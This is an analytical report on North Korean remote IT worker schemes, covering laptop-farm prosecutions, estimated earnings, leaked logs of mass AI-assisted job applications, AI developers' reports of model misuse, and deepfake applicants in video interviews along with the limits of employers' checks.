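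Overseas workers could also get American identities online. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran Upworksell, a website where they could buy or rent the identities of Americans to use on freelance platforms. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme That Generated Income* (2026), he managed as many as 871 proxy identities and paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to keep computers at their homes. The Justice Department reported when Didenko pleaded guilty that a customer who was unhappy with the Virginia farm had him send the customer's computer to Chapman's farm instead in the autumn of 2023. A judge sentenced Didenko to 60 months in prison in February 2026.

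Some people lent the workers their identities for a fee. A lent identity can pass checks that a stolen one cannot easily pass, such as a drug test, because the owner can take the test in person. According to *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, defendants who pleaded guilty in November 2025 had helped workers get past employers' vetting, including drug tests. When facilitators also appear on camera or sit interviews, the scheme comes close to proxy interviewing.

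### The Texas raids and the Ohio indictment

Between 21 and 25 September 2026, the FBI searched or took other action at more than 40 Texas homes that were known or suspected laptop farms. It seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices, the Justice Department (2026) announced on 13 October. Joseph Rothrock, head of the FBI's Dallas office, said each laptop potentially represented one company that had hired a North Korean worker (quoted in North Texas e-News, *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network*, 2026).

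Investigators found fewer than five devices in each of the Texas homes, compared with more than 90 laptops in Chapman's house. Earlier, in June 2025, the FBI raided 21 sites in 14 states and seized about 137 laptops, or about 6.5 per site, according to Nextgov's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North Korean IT worker schemes* (2025). The scheme may have moved to many small farms to limit the damage from any one raid. But the FBI chose which homes to search, and three sets of numbers are weak evidence of a trend.

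On the same day, the department announced an Ohio indictment charging 14 people, including two arrested Americans, Michael James Bostelle and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo. Prosecutors allege that the scheme reached more than 70 companies, used the identities of 25 Americans and earned at least $3 million, according to The Straits Times' *DOJ arrests two, seizes 187 devices in North Korean laptop farm crackdown* (2026). Some of those Americans allegedly let the group use their names for a share of the proceeds. These claims have not been tested in court.

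According to the department's announcement, the workers applied for jobs from 2019 to about July 2025. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, reports that the two Americans took part in the scheme from 2019 to 2026. The department did not answer Greig's question about whether the indictment was connected to the Texas raids, so they may be separate operations.

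The table compares the cases for which prosecutors have given enough figures. The last column is the workers' pay divided by the number of companies.

| Case | Period | Companies | Workers' pay | Outcome | Pay per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, Arizona | 2020–2023 | 311 | $17.1 million | 102 months | about $55,000 |
| Wang and Wang, New Jersey | 2021–2024 | over 100 | over $5 million | 108 and 92 months | about $50,000 |
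| Bostelle and Pena, Ohio indictment | 2019–2025 or 2026 | over 70 | about $3 million | charged | about $43,000 |
| Prince, New York | 2020–2024 | over 64 | $943,000 | 18 months | about $15,000 |
| Knoot, Tennessee | 2022–2023 | at least 4 | over $250,000 | 18 months | about $63,000 |

These averages are well below a year's salary for an American software engineer, so many of the jobs must have been part-time or short contracts, or have ended early. The worker who posed as Thomas H. and earned almost $200,000 from one employer was unusually successful.

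### What employers lose

Employers often get some work from a false worker, so the wages overstate this part of the loss. The clean-up can cost more than the wages, because a company that learns a stranger has been using its network has to audit and repair every system the worker could reach. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (2026), Knoot's four or more employers paid over $250,000 in wages and then over $500,000 for audits and repairs. In Prince's case, the companies paid $943,000 in wages and more than $1 million afterwards. The New Jersey employers lost at least $3 million in legal fees, repairs and other damage.

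The worker also has a legitimate password, which gives access to whatever the job requires. The worker hired as Lan Duc N. by the Californian defence contractor, which makes equipment that uses AI, downloaded technical files between January and April 2024. Some were marked as subject to US arms export controls. The job paid the worker $33,757 in total, so the files were probably worth more to North Korea than the salary.

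Some workers steal money directly. In June 2025 prosecutors charged four North Koreans with stealing more than $750,000 in virtual currency from two companies, after getting jobs in the industry to win the companies' trust, according to the Justice Department's *Nine Charged with Alleged Scheme to Generate Revenue for North Korean Government* (2025). Others turn to extortion when they are discovered. In *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud*, Fisch, Junck and other lawyers at the firm Skadden cite FBI warnings that workers have held companies' code hostage and in some instances published it.

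An employer may also have broken the law. Paying a worker from a sanctioned country can violate US sanctions, and giving that worker restricted technical data can violate export controls. So far the government has treated deceived employers as victims. Fisch and colleagues found that neither the Justice Department nor the Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, had brought a case against a company that hired such workers unknowingly. They warn that a company with a weak compliance programme could still face criminal charges, and that the sanctions office could respond with anything from a warning letter to a fine. Their firm sells advice on this, but the risk is real, because each new official warning makes it harder for an employer to claim it could not have known.

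Government bodies are targets too. Workers in the Chapman case tried and failed to get jobs at Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service, according to WBHM's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme*. In August 2026 it emerged that a federal agency had hired a North Korean IT worker and that the FBI was investigating (Alger, 2026, *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating*). The agency has not been named, and it is hard to tell which of the government's checks failed without knowing whether the worker was on its own staff or came through a contractor.

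### How much the scheme earns

The most widely quoted estimate is $250 million to $600 million a year, which Fisch and colleagues trace to a United Nations Security Council document of March 2024. News reports, including Fortune's, often shorten it to "up to $600 million". In a May 2022 advisory, the FBI and the State and Treasury departments put the total at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and said a single worker could earn up to $300,000.

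No one outside North Korea has the scheme's accounts, so a total like this has to be estimated from the number of workers and their average earnings. At $300,000 each, 2,000 workers would bring in $600 million, but only the most successful earn that much. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Treasury's sanctions of 28 October 2026 name six workers who have together earned at least $750,000 since 2025 for one North Korean company, or about $68,000 a year each. At that rate, it would take about 3,700 workers to earn $250 million and 8,800 to earn $600 million. The US government says only that there are "thousands", which fits either number.

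The five court cases in the table total about $26 million over some seven years, roughly a tenth of the UN's low estimate for a single year. They are not the only prosecutions, and the workers also take jobs outside the United States. Court figures also tend to grow as investigators work through the records. In Chapman's case, the figure rose from at least $6.8 million at indictment, as HR Dive reported at the time, to $17.1 million. Even so, if the UN's range is right, American investigators have found only a small part of the scheme. The range could also be too high, and no public evidence shows whether it is.

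Profit is also lower than total wages, because facilitators and the people who move the money take a share. The October sanctions covered two Russians, Ilya Boykov and Vitold Obertas, whom the Treasury accuses of laundering or converting about $3.5 million each in cryptocurrency for a North Korean front company. The sanctions also covered a North Korean responsible for making sure a team of workers in Russia met its earnings targets.

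### What AI changed

The scheme is older than the current AI tools. The Ohio indictment goes back to 2019, and Chapman's farm had been running for two years when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Wandee C.'s first known job began in April 2022, seven months before the release. According to an indictment published by the Justice Department, the workers in those years bought forged documents from people and websites, or put their own photographs on real people's documents.

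AI has since made parts of the work easier. It can write CVs and portfolios for invented careers, and the workers use it to apply in bulk and to alter their faces on video. Fisch and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that workers use AI coding assistants to produce mediocre code, so one person can hold several jobs without attracting complaints. This is plausible, and it would raise earnings per worker. One of the companies the Treasury sanctioned in October had helped workers use AI to get hired.

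Facilitators sometimes help the workers get AI tools. The FBI lists help with buying AI models among the services Americans have provided, alongside background-check programs, bank accounts and laptop farms.

AI cannot supply a physical address to receive a laptop, or a social security number that matches government records. The workers still have to get these from real people, and they seem to be relying on them more. The Justice Department said in October 2026 that North Korean workers were increasingly recruiting American facilitators, and for a wider range of tasks. It attributed this to better detection by companies and to law enforcement. Easier applications could also increase the demand for facilitators, since a worker who wins more jobs needs more places to send the laptops.

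## Mass applications: what the operatives' logs show

Court records show what false workers do once hired, but they contain little about how many applications it takes to get a job. The best figures on that come from Nisos, a company that sells investigations of employees and job applicants. It got them after a suspected North Korean worker applied for a job there.

### How Nisos got the records

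In June 2025, a man calling himself Joseph applied to Nisos for a remote job as lead AI architect. He claimed to live in Florida, and his résumé repeated phrases from the job advertisement. According to Nisos' 2026 report, *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (DPRK means North Korea), staff found three résumés under his name elsewhere, which listed two universities and many different employers. On a video call, they asked him about a hurricane they had made up. He looked at another screen, said "How can I say?" and then answered.

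Nisos decided to play along and worked with law enforcement. *The Cell* (2026), by Rubrik, a security company that co-produces a podcast about the case, describes what happened next. Nisos hired Joseph on a fake contract and sent a laptop with monitoring software to the Florida address he gave. When staff turned on its camera, they saw a closet full of other companies' laptops. Joseph then logged into his own Google account on the Nisos laptop. His saved passwords there included one for the chat service Discord, where Nisos found the working records of a 22-person team.

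The team had an administrator, managers and team leads. Each operative ran between one and four invented applicants, according to Nisos' *People, Process, Personas*. The team used a dashboard to track applications, interviews and offers, and a leaderboard to rank its members. A Discord channel called "horror" collected failed attempts so that others could learn from them. Other North Korean teams seem to work similarly. *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits*, from Flare, which also sells security services, describes internal documents that count applications per person and per group.

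These records are better evidence than a survey or a vendor's estimate, because the team kept them for its own use and did not know outsiders could see them. But an operative who wants to climb a leaderboard has a reason to exaggerate. Offers are probably the most reliable count, since the whole team would expect a job to follow.

The period the figures cover is also uncertain. Nisos dates them from December 2024 to September 2025, while Rubrik says the team sent 160,000 applications between June and September. Nisos investigated for about four months, so Rubrik may have confused the length of the investigation with the period the records cover. The calculations below use Nisos's dates.

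### From application to offer

Nisos (2026) published the totals in June 2026. The table adds the pass rates and the leaderboard figures that Rubrik reported for the most active operative.

| Step | Whole team | Passed from the step before | Average per operative | Most active operative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 166,893 | – | 7,586 | 26,688 |
| Interviews | 21,645 | 13% | 984 | 5,781 |
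| Offers | 76 | 0.35% | 3.5 | – |

About one application in eight led to an interview, and about one interview in 285 led to an offer. The team therefore needed about 2,200 applications for each offer. (Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* gives 0.35% as the rate from application to offer, but that is the rate from interview to offer. The rate from application to offer is about 0.046%.)

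Nisos's published summaries don't define "interview", and the count is hard to believe if it means a proper conversation. Nine months contain about 195 working days, so the average operative sent 39 applications and had five interviews a day. The most active one would have had 30 interviews a day, which would take 15 hours at half an hour each. Either the count includes something shorter, such as recruiters' phone calls or automated tests, or colleagues took some of the interviews, or the operative inflated the number.

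This affects how the two stages compare. Suppose that each application that got past the first look led to four recorded interviews on average. The 21,645 interviews would then represent about 5,400 applications, or one in 31 of those sent, and one in 71 of these would have led to an offer. The interview stage would still be harder to pass, but only by a factor of about two, compared with a factor of 37 in the raw figures. The figure of 2,200 applications per offer would stay the same, because it does not depend on how the team counted interviews.

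Even one in 71 is a low rate. When an employer interviews ten people for a job, each has a one in ten chance on average, so something in the later stages was stopping most of these candidates, though the totals don't show what. Some probably gave weak answers or aroused suspicion, some may have failed a later check, and others no doubt lost to a better candidate.

The published totals also do not show how many of the 76 offered jobs the operatives started or how long they kept them. Ryan LaSalle, the chief executive of Nisos, recalls in Rubrik's account that the team would announce a colleague's "dream job" and then, days later, that he had lost it.

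### Why one success in 2,200 is enough

The prosecuted schemes earned, on average, between $15,000 and $63,000 per company. If an offer was worth that much to the Nisos team, each application was worth between about $7 and $29, before facilitators took their share. The true figure is probably lower, because the court cases count only companies that paid wages. Still, an application that takes a few minutes is worth sending for that average return, even though it will almost certainly fail.

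If tailoring an application by hand takes an hour, one offer would take 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work, not counting interviews. At five minutes each, the applications take about 180 hours, or less than five weeks. Nisos reports that team leads pushed for volume and that operatives used résumé generators to produce thousands of tailored submissions. Before language models existed, people could send the same CV to hundreds of employers, but they could not tailor each one that quickly. No one has published similar logs from before 2022, so it isn't possible to measure how much AI raised the team's output or its success rate.

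If only half the recorded interviews were half-hour conversations with one interviewer, those interviews took about 5,400 hours of employers' time, nearly three years of work for one person. An interview takes about as much of the employer's time as the candidate's, but an application written in minutes takes longer to read carefully than to send, which now makes the first stage of hiring a poor place to sort people.

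References are a weak check too. The Nisos operatives vouched for one another's invented applicants by posing as former employers or colleagues. Bad workers normally struggle to get a reference because it has to come from an independent person with a reputation to protect, but a team that supplies both the applicant and the referee can produce one with almost no effort.

### PurpleDelta

In August 2026 a second security company, Recorded Future, described very similar work in *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*. The report covers several groups of workers, probably based in China. One of them applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025. About 41% of these companies were in software and IT services and 26% in staffing and consulting, and roughly 80% were in North America.

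Much of the evidence comes from the workers' own screen recordings, which captured job interviews and meetings at companies where they already worked. Recorded Future does not explain how it obtained the recordings. It found at least 22 invented applicants across the groups and judged it highly likely that the workers held jobs at ten or more organisations. Dividing ten by 1,100 does not give a success rate, because the 1,100 companies come from one group and the ten employers from several.

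In some cases the workers applied for at least 60 jobs a day, and they sometimes applied for the same job under several names. At 60 a day, they would have reached 1,100 companies once each in less than four weeks, so they either did not keep up that pace or applied repeatedly to the same firms. The Nisos team's average of 39 applications per operative per working day is of the same order of magnitude. Because of repeat applications, the Nisos total of 166,893 may cover far fewer vacancies.

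The number 22 refers to operatives in the Nisos report and to invented applicants in the Recorded Future report. Up to 22 operatives with one to four identities each could have run as many as 88 identities. The team Nisos studied talked on Discord and tracked its work on a dashboard, and Nisos has moderate confidence that some members were in Taraksan, North Korea. The workers Recorded Future studied coordinated on Telegram and Slack, kept their lists in Google Sheets and had many links to the Chinese city of Shenyang.

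There is weak evidence that Nisos and Recorded Future saw some of the same people. The two internet addresses that Joseph used with Nisos are also on Recorded Future's list of addresses linked to PurpleDelta. But Nisos thinks they belong to a commercial VPN service (which hides where a user is connecting from) that is popular in China, and many unrelated customers could share them. Nisos had also published the addresses before Recorded Future's report came out.

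PurpleDelta is Recorded Future's label for North Korean IT workers in general, so it would cover the Nisos team whether or not the two companies watched the same individuals. The reports are best read as two partial views of one kind of operation, so their totals should not be added together.

Alexander Leslie, a senior adviser at Recorded Future, told ITPro that the scale of PurpleDelta's operation "is easy to miss when a company sees only ..." (*‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’*). He also said the workers recover quickly when an employer exposes one identity, because they can continue under a new name. Group-IB, a security company, traced one developer account that advertised for work under a new name in 2024 while its technical profile stayed largely the same. An employer that rejects a false applicant may therefore receive another application from the same person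 a week later.

### What the AI companies saw

AI developers can see what these workers ask their models to do. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) reported that the company had banned dozens of accounts whose behaviour matched public descriptions of the North Korean scheme. The users had ChatGPT write résumés, online profiles and cover letters for invented applicants, often tailored to a particular job. They also created false referees and generated answers to interview questions. After apparently getting jobs, they used it to write code and messages to colleagues, and to make excuses for avoiding video calls.

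Four months later, OpenAI described a second set of banned accounts whose users were trying to automate the work. They tried to generate résumés in bulk from job descriptions, lists of skills and profiles of invented applicants, and asked about building tools to track applications. OpenAI distinguished a core group from people who seemed to be its contractors, some of them perhaps in Africa, who filled in applications and asked when they would be paid. OpenAI could not determine anyone's nationality or judge how often the applications succeeded. The Nisos records are valuable partly because they include job offers, which OpenAI could not see.

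Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) breaks down how North Korean workers used its model, Claude. Front-end development (the visible parts of a website or app) made up 61% of their activity, general programming 26%, interview preparation 10% and back-end development 3%. About 80% of the use was consistent with someone already in a job. These are shares of activity on one company's product. They don't measure where AI helped most, because a résumé takes one short request while a month of programming takes hundreds.

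Anthropic went further, concluding that these workers could not write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, and Anthropic argues that AI has removed the limit this training placed on how many it can deploy. Anthropic's simulated examples of the workers' requests include questions about how to check whether a programming language is installed and what a smiley means.

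But people ask for help with what they find hard, so a log of their requests makes them look less capable than they are. Good programmers also ask AI to write routine code. Anthropic found the accounts through public reports and information that other companies shared privately, so they may not be typical of the scheme. Recorded Future's recordings support the claim for some workers, because they show operators reading ChatGPT's interview answers aloud word for word, even when the answers were wrong. In another recording, a manager praised an operator's coding but criticised their absences and poor communication. The manager could not have known how much of the code the operator had written.

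The workers also take a risk by using AI at every step, because the AI company can see more of their workflow than any single employer. OpenAI notes that it could follow the whole process, from the first résumé to the excuses they made once hired, and share what it learned with other companies and the authorities.

### One advertisement, 400 applications

*We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* (Losowsky, 2026) describes mass applications from an employer's side. Losowsky, an editor at the news organisations The Markup and CalMatters, advertised for an engineer and received more than 400 applications within 12 hours. The form asked candidates why they wanted to work there, and many answers followed the same four-sentence pattern, with each sentence summarising a section of the organisation's website or the job advertisement. A few included the words "ChatGPT says".

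Several applicants with different names shared phone numbers or email addresses, and two quite different résumés listed the same name, address and phone number. One applicant claimed to have worked closely with journalists while employed by a trucking company. Another falsely claimed to have built The Markup's own website.

Losowsky took the advertisement off ZipRecruiter, Glassdoor and Indeed in less than a day and relied on the organisation's own outreach. Suspicious applications then fell to a small number, and the organisation found a strong shortlist and hired someone from it. This is one employer's account, with no count of how many of the 400 were fake and no evidence that any came from North Korea. It does show that the channel mattered a great deal, because only the places advertising the job changed.

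Losowsky also interviewed a suspicious candidate whose résumé listed a company where Losowsky knew someone. This contact confirmed that the candidate had worked there and recommended him highly. On the video call, the candidate said it was freezing in his North Carolina town on a day when the temperature there was 82°F (28°C). Losowsky later sent the contact a screenshot, and the contact replied that this was not the person the company had hired. The reference was honest and accurate evidence of the real worker's ability, but it became useful only when the contact compared the faces.

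Other employers report similar surges in applications, though the figures are rough. Al Pascual, the founder of Scamnetic, which sells protection against scams, told AARP that an opening that once drew 20 applicants in a good week might now draw 500 to 1,000. He blames scammers' use of AI, but his figures don't separate scammers from genuine applicants.

### Honest applicants in the same pile

Honest people have good reasons to apply widely with AI. Losowsky cites a report that 65% of jobseekers use AI automation tools to find work, and sympathises with them because applications take a long time and many employers use AI to read them. The Markup did not prohibit AI help. Someone who uses AI to send 200 applications under their own name, with their own work history, may annoy recruiters but does not misrepresent who they are.

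When each vacancy draws more applicants, each applicant's chance falls, so applicants have reason to apply for more jobs, which raises the number of applications further. This happens without any fraud, and fraudulent applications add to it. As on Freelancer.com, the text of an application is then a weaker sign of how much the applicant wants the job.

If an employer rejects every application that looks AI-written in order to remove fakes, most of the people it rejects will be honest. Suppose 100 of 400 applications are fraudulent and all of them use AI, as do 65% of the 300 honest ones. A perfect detector of AI writing would flag the 100 frauds and 195 honest applicants, so about two-thirds of those flagged would be honest. The figure of 100 is hypothetical, but the problem remains unless frauds heavily outnumber honest applicants who use AI.

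Losowsky's list of warning signs mixes the two kinds of evidence. Similar answers and résumé layouts suggest that people used the same tools, and several honest applicants who pasted the same question into ChatGPT might well get near-identical replies. A phone number that appears under several names, or a work history that contradicts the applicant's LinkedIn profile, is evidence about identity and harder to explain innocently. These identity clues are also easy to check, but some are visible only when comparing many applications. Job boards could make those comparisons across employers far better than any one employer can.

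Taking the advertisement off the job boards worked for The Markup, but an honest engineer outside its network who checked Indeed the next day would not have seen the job.

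## Altered faces and stolen identities in video interviews

The contact who exposed Losowsky's impostor knew what the real engineer looked like. Interviewers usually don't, because they have never met the candidate. A video call shows them that someone with a certain face can answer questions, but it does not connect that face with the name on the CV. A fraudulent worker can exploit this without altering the video. Software that replaces a face during a live call also means that the face on the screen may not belong to the person speaking.

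### KnowBe4's new engineer

KnowBe4, which trains companies' staff to recognise fraudulent emails and similar tricks, hired a North Korean worker as a principal software engineer. Its chief executive, Sjouwerman (2024), disclosed this in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*. *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere!*, by his colleague Grimes, gives a fuller account.

The applicant called himself Kyle and said he was a US-born citizen who had studied in Hong Kong and worked for several large American companies. He was using a real American's name and personal details without consent. Kyle had four separate Zoom interviews, sent a copy of what looked like a government identity card and named referees, who praised him. The background check found nothing wrong, and KnowBe4 hired him.

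Kyle then made an excuse for having his laptop sent to an address that wasn't in his paperwork. At 9:55 pm on 15 July 2024, security software on the laptop warned KnowBe4 that someone was trying to install a program that steals passwords. An employee who thought it was only a technical problem messaged Kyle to offer help. Kyle replied that he had been fixing a slow router, said he couldn't join an audio call and eventually stopped answering. At about 10:20 pm, KnowBe4 cut the laptop off from its network. It later shared its data with the FBI and the security company Mandiant, and concluded that Kyle was a North Korean operative working through a laptop farm.

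In an FAQ, KnowBe4 (2024) said that its software had blocked the malicious program and that Kyle had opened only his own email inbox. New employees there are limited to email, messaging and video calls until they finish their training. These claims come from the company itself, which sells protection against this kind of deception. But disclosing the incident was embarrassing, and the company had no legal duty to do so if no data was lost.

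None of the hiring steps exposed Kyle. He gave himself away within minutes by attacking the laptop, which most workers in the scheme don't do. If he had only written code, as the workers in the New Jersey case did, KnowBe4 might have kept paying him for months.

### Correct answers to the wrong questions

Someone made Kyle's photograph by using AI to put his own face on a stock picture of a stranger in formal clothes, apparently to make him look more professional. When KnowBe4's staff compared the photograph with the man on the video calls, the two matched because both showed his real face. People often cite the case as an example of a deepfake applicant, but neither account mentions any alteration of the live video.

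Most of the other checks also gave KnowBe4 accurate information that did not settle who Kyle was.

| Check | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Four video interviews | The man on the calls was the man in the photograph | Whether he was the American named on the application |
| Background check | The American had no criminal record or similar warning sign | Whether the applicant was that American |
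| References | The people he named spoke well of him | Whether they were real former colleagues |
| Laptop delivery | Someone at the address accepted it | Whether the applicant was there |

The identity card is an exception, since KnowBe4 accepted a card that was presumably forged. Software that examines identity documents might have caught it, but only 7% of recruiting leaders used such software in 2024, according to *Mitigate rising candidate fraud through identity verification* (2026), a summary of a Gartner report by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software.

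Kyle used a real American's identity and was willing to appear on video. KnowBe4 had expected its background check to catch invented people, who have no history to find, and had believed that North Korean applicants avoided cameras. Searching more databases would have turned up more about the American but nothing about Kyle.

The records did contain some clues. In his list of lessons, Sjouwerman notes that the names were inconsistent and advises employers to look for addresses and birth dates that differ between sources. KnowBe4's check at the time concentrated on past crimes and other traditional warning signs. Looking for contradictions would have been more useful, though it would also flag honest people who have married or moved house, or whose records contain a clerical error.

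To connect the face with the name, KnowBe4 needed a picture of the real American from a source that Kyle did not control, or someone who knew the real American. The company responded by sending new employees' laptops to a nearby UPS shop, where the person collecting must show photo identification. This forces someone to appear in person, but Grimes warns that the people who collect laptops often carry a false card with the employee's name and their own photograph, which would pass the shop's check. He advises employers to check that the collector is also the person they interviewed.

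Video is still the most common defence. Gartner (2025) reported in October that 81% of organisations were turning to video interviews to combat candidate fraud, and cautioned that the interviews may help catch fraud but won't prevent it.

### Applicants who wore someone else's face

Vidoc Security Lab, a start-up that sells tools for finding security flaws in code, met two applicants who seem to have used live face-swapping software. According to the company's *Fake Engineer*, the first passed a screening call and two coding interviews before a final conversation with a founder. The founder noticed a blurred picture, a delay between voice and lips, and an accent that did not fit the country on the CV. The camera then froze and the applicant could not restart it. He had solved the coding problems well and explained his reasoning, so the false face hid his identity rather than a lack of skill.

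The later applicant, "Bratislav", claimed to live in Serbia and had approached the company on LinkedIn. He seemed normal to Vidoc's recruiter in a first call. In the technical interview, Vidoc co-founder Dawid Moczadło saw that he looked nothing like his LinkedIn photograph and closely resembled Sławomir Mentzen, a well-known Polish politician. Moczadło asked him to hold a hand in front of his face, which tends to disrupt face-altering software. Fortune (2025) reports that Bratislav refused and Moczadło ended the call. Vidoc has a recording and its interviewers' judgement but no forensic test. Still, the resemblance and the refusal together leave few innocent explanations.

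Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection software, found two more deepfakes among applicants for its own jobs. It called the first "Ivan X", and *Think You Won't Be Targeted by Deepfake Candidates?* (Aldrich, 2025) describes his interviews for a senior engineering post. His expressions lagged behind his words, he paused oddly at an unexpected question, and Pindrop's software reported a face swap. Eight days later he applied again through another recruiter, with the same name and credentials but a different face. Pindrop let the interview go ahead and thought the fake had improved.

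The second applicant, "Shamar", was more convincing. According to *Why Your Hiring Process is Now a Cybersecurity Vulnerability* (Shahbuddin, 2025), he had a sharper picture, better English and a CV that raised no suspicion. He had also got a verification badge on his LinkedIn profile by passing an identity check with a Jamaican government document. The badge shows that someone once presented an acceptable document for that account, but it cannot confirm who is on a video call weeks later.

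Pindrop also linked both men to North Korea through their internet addresses. This evidence is weaker than the face swaps, at least for Shamar, because his address belonged to a commercial VPN that North Korean workers are known to use but that anyone can buy.

In January 2026 Jason Rebholz, who runs the start-up Evoke Security, interviewed an applicant for a security research job who turned out to have an artificial face, according to IT Brew's *An AI security company's tango with a deepfake applicant* (2026). The applicant had tried to keep the camera off, and his skin looked like smooth plastic. Rebholz suspected a fake but hesitated to say so for fear of rejecting a real person, and detection software confirmed his suspicion only afterwards, according to ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant*. A recruiter with a full day of calls is likely to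 be even more reluctant than a security specialist to voice such a suspicion.

### A novice, an old computer and 70 minutes

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how hard it is to fake a face on a live video call. A researcher with no image manipulation experience and little knowledge of deepfakes used free tools, computer-generated portraits of people who don't exist, and a five-year-old computer with an ordinary graphics card. Within 70 minutes, the researcher had a working false face and could switch between several. A more powerful graphics card and a little more time gave a sharper result.

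Unit 42 called the result passable but did not show it to recruiters who were expecting a real candidate, so the test shows how much effort a fake takes, not how likely it is to fool a recruiter. That effort is tiny compared with the wages in the prosecuted North Korean cases, and someone who has spent an hour or so learning the technique can reuse it for every later interview. Unit 42 points out that one person can interview for the same job several times with different faces, and can avoid being recognized from an FBI wanted poster.

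The fakes still had flaws. Quick head movements distorted the face, sudden changes of light showed at its edges, and the lips ran slightly behind the voice. Passing a hand over the face seemed to be the most effective test. In Spence's terms, this request is a good screening device, because an honest candidate can comply in a second, while an impostor may lose the job. Fortune (2025) described a case in which the recruiter Bettina Liporazzi asked a candidate to wave a hand in front of the face. The candidate, who had been on camera for 30 seconds, left the call at once.

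Asking a candidate to wave exposes a fake face only while the software handles hands badly. Unit 42 ran its test around the spring of 2025 and warned that these limitations were rapidly disappearing, so an employer in late 2026 should not treat a normal-looking wave as proof of a real face.

### How firm the North Korean link is

The FBI first warned in June 2022 about deepfakes in interviews for remote jobs, according to Halbert's Pindrop article *Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* (2026). Some of the complaints behind that warning described on-screen movements that did not fully match the audio.

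CrowdStrike (2025), a security company that investigates break-ins for clients, judged that North Korean operatives "very likely" use live deepfakes to hide their identities in interviews. During its investigations, it saw operatives search for terms related to live face-swapping, download a face-swapping app and pay for the premium version. This is good evidence that some of them meant to use such a tool, but it doesn't show how many did, or whether a swapped face ever helped anyone get hired. CrowdStrike says that some technical details remain speculative, and in its web summary of the report it says only that the workers "reportedly" use the technology.

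The report also says that CrowdStrike investigated more than 320 cases in the year to June 2025 in which these workers had obtained jobs as remote developers, up 220% from the year before. CrowdStrike's 2026 report says the group's activity doubled again. The first figure covers fraudulent employment of every kind, and neither shows how often the workers altered their faces.

The workers can more simply use a forged licence like those in the New Jersey case and appear on camera undisguised, as Kyle did. A live face swap mainly helps someone who needs to match an existing picture, has already failed an interview at the same firm or fears recognition. Face swaps should therefore be less common than forged documents, and the official advice is consistent with this. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which agencies from 11 countries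 issued on 31 July, lists apparently manipulated video as one warning sign among many. It gives more space to forged documents and to real people who stand in for the workers.

### How well people and software spot a false face

Halbert cites research from King's College London and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, which found that people tell AI-generated media from authentic media about 50% of the time, no better than chance. But that figure covers AI-generated media in general, and an interviewer on a live call can ask the candidate to turn or wave. Unit 42 reports that researchers at New York University found such requests helped people recognise live fakes with high accuracy, though it gives no number.

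The known cases probably overstate how well interviewers spot fakes, because people can't report a fake they didn't notice. Liporazzi, Rebholz and Vidoc's founders all noticed something wrong, but Vidoc's earlier applicant passed two coding interviews before being caught. Liporazzi said she might have missed the fake she interviewed if she hadn't recently read about a similar case.

Software detected both of Pindrop's applicants. Shahbuddin does not say how many real faces the same software flagged by mistake, or how many false ones it missed, and an employer would need both numbers to judge it. The share of warnings that are correct is

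p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of interviewed candidates who use a face swap, d is the share of face swaps that the software catches and f is the share of honest candidates it flags. Suppose that one candidate in 500 uses a face swap, and that the software catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest people. In 10,000 interviews it would catch 19 of the 20 impostors and flag about 100 honest candidates, so only 16% of its warnings would be correct. For most warnings to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than about one honest candidate in 500. If one candidate in five used a face swap, the same software would be right 96% of the time.

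Detection software with a 1% false positive rate could still help an interviewer decide when to ask a candidate to wave or join a second call, but a flag from it would be a poor reason to reject someone.

Questions can also expose an impostor whose face is real. KnowBe4 continued to receive applications from suspected North Korean workers and sometimes interviewed them to learn about their methods. *KnowBe4 Interviews a Fake North Korean Employee* (Grimes, 2025) describes "Mario", who used a real American's name and said he had grown up in Dallas. He paused for 5 to 15 seconds before each answer while he repeated the question, and he wrongly agreed that Bill Gates still headed Microsoft. He also endorsed the hot chicken at the Dallas "book repository", a famous landmark that Grimes had presented as a restaurant.

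Agreeing that a landmark serves chicken is strong evidence. Mario's accent and love of badminton, also on Grimes's list, are much weaker signs because plenty of honest Americans share them. Interviewers can also get technical facts wrong. When Grimes faulted Mario for confusing types of cryptography, he mistakenly listed Diffie-Hellman, a method for agreeing on a secret key, as a digital signature. Halbert notes that US law protects applicants from discrimination based on national origin, including their accent, so an employer that uses an accent as evidence of fraud also takes a legal risk.

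### How common deepfake applicants are

Pindrop has published the most detailed count. In April 2025 it advertised for a software engineer and received 541 applications in five days. Staff flagged 101 as potentially fraudulent because their CVs and online profiles showed warning signs, such as employers that were shell companies. They advanced a large portion of the other 440 and found three applicants whom they linked to North Korea. One of the three, Shamar, was the only confirmed face swap among the 541 applicants, or about 0.2%. The real number could be higher, because some of the 101 flagged applicants may also have used face swaps if interviewed.

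Pindrop's other figures need more care because they seem to describe only four people. The company says that one in four of its North Korea-linked applicants used a deepfake in a live interview. It also reports that one applicant in 343 was linked to North Korea, which is consistent with four of the roughly 1,370 people who applied for the two jobs. But by its own account two of those four, Ivan and Shamar, had swapped faces, which would be half of them rather than a quarter.

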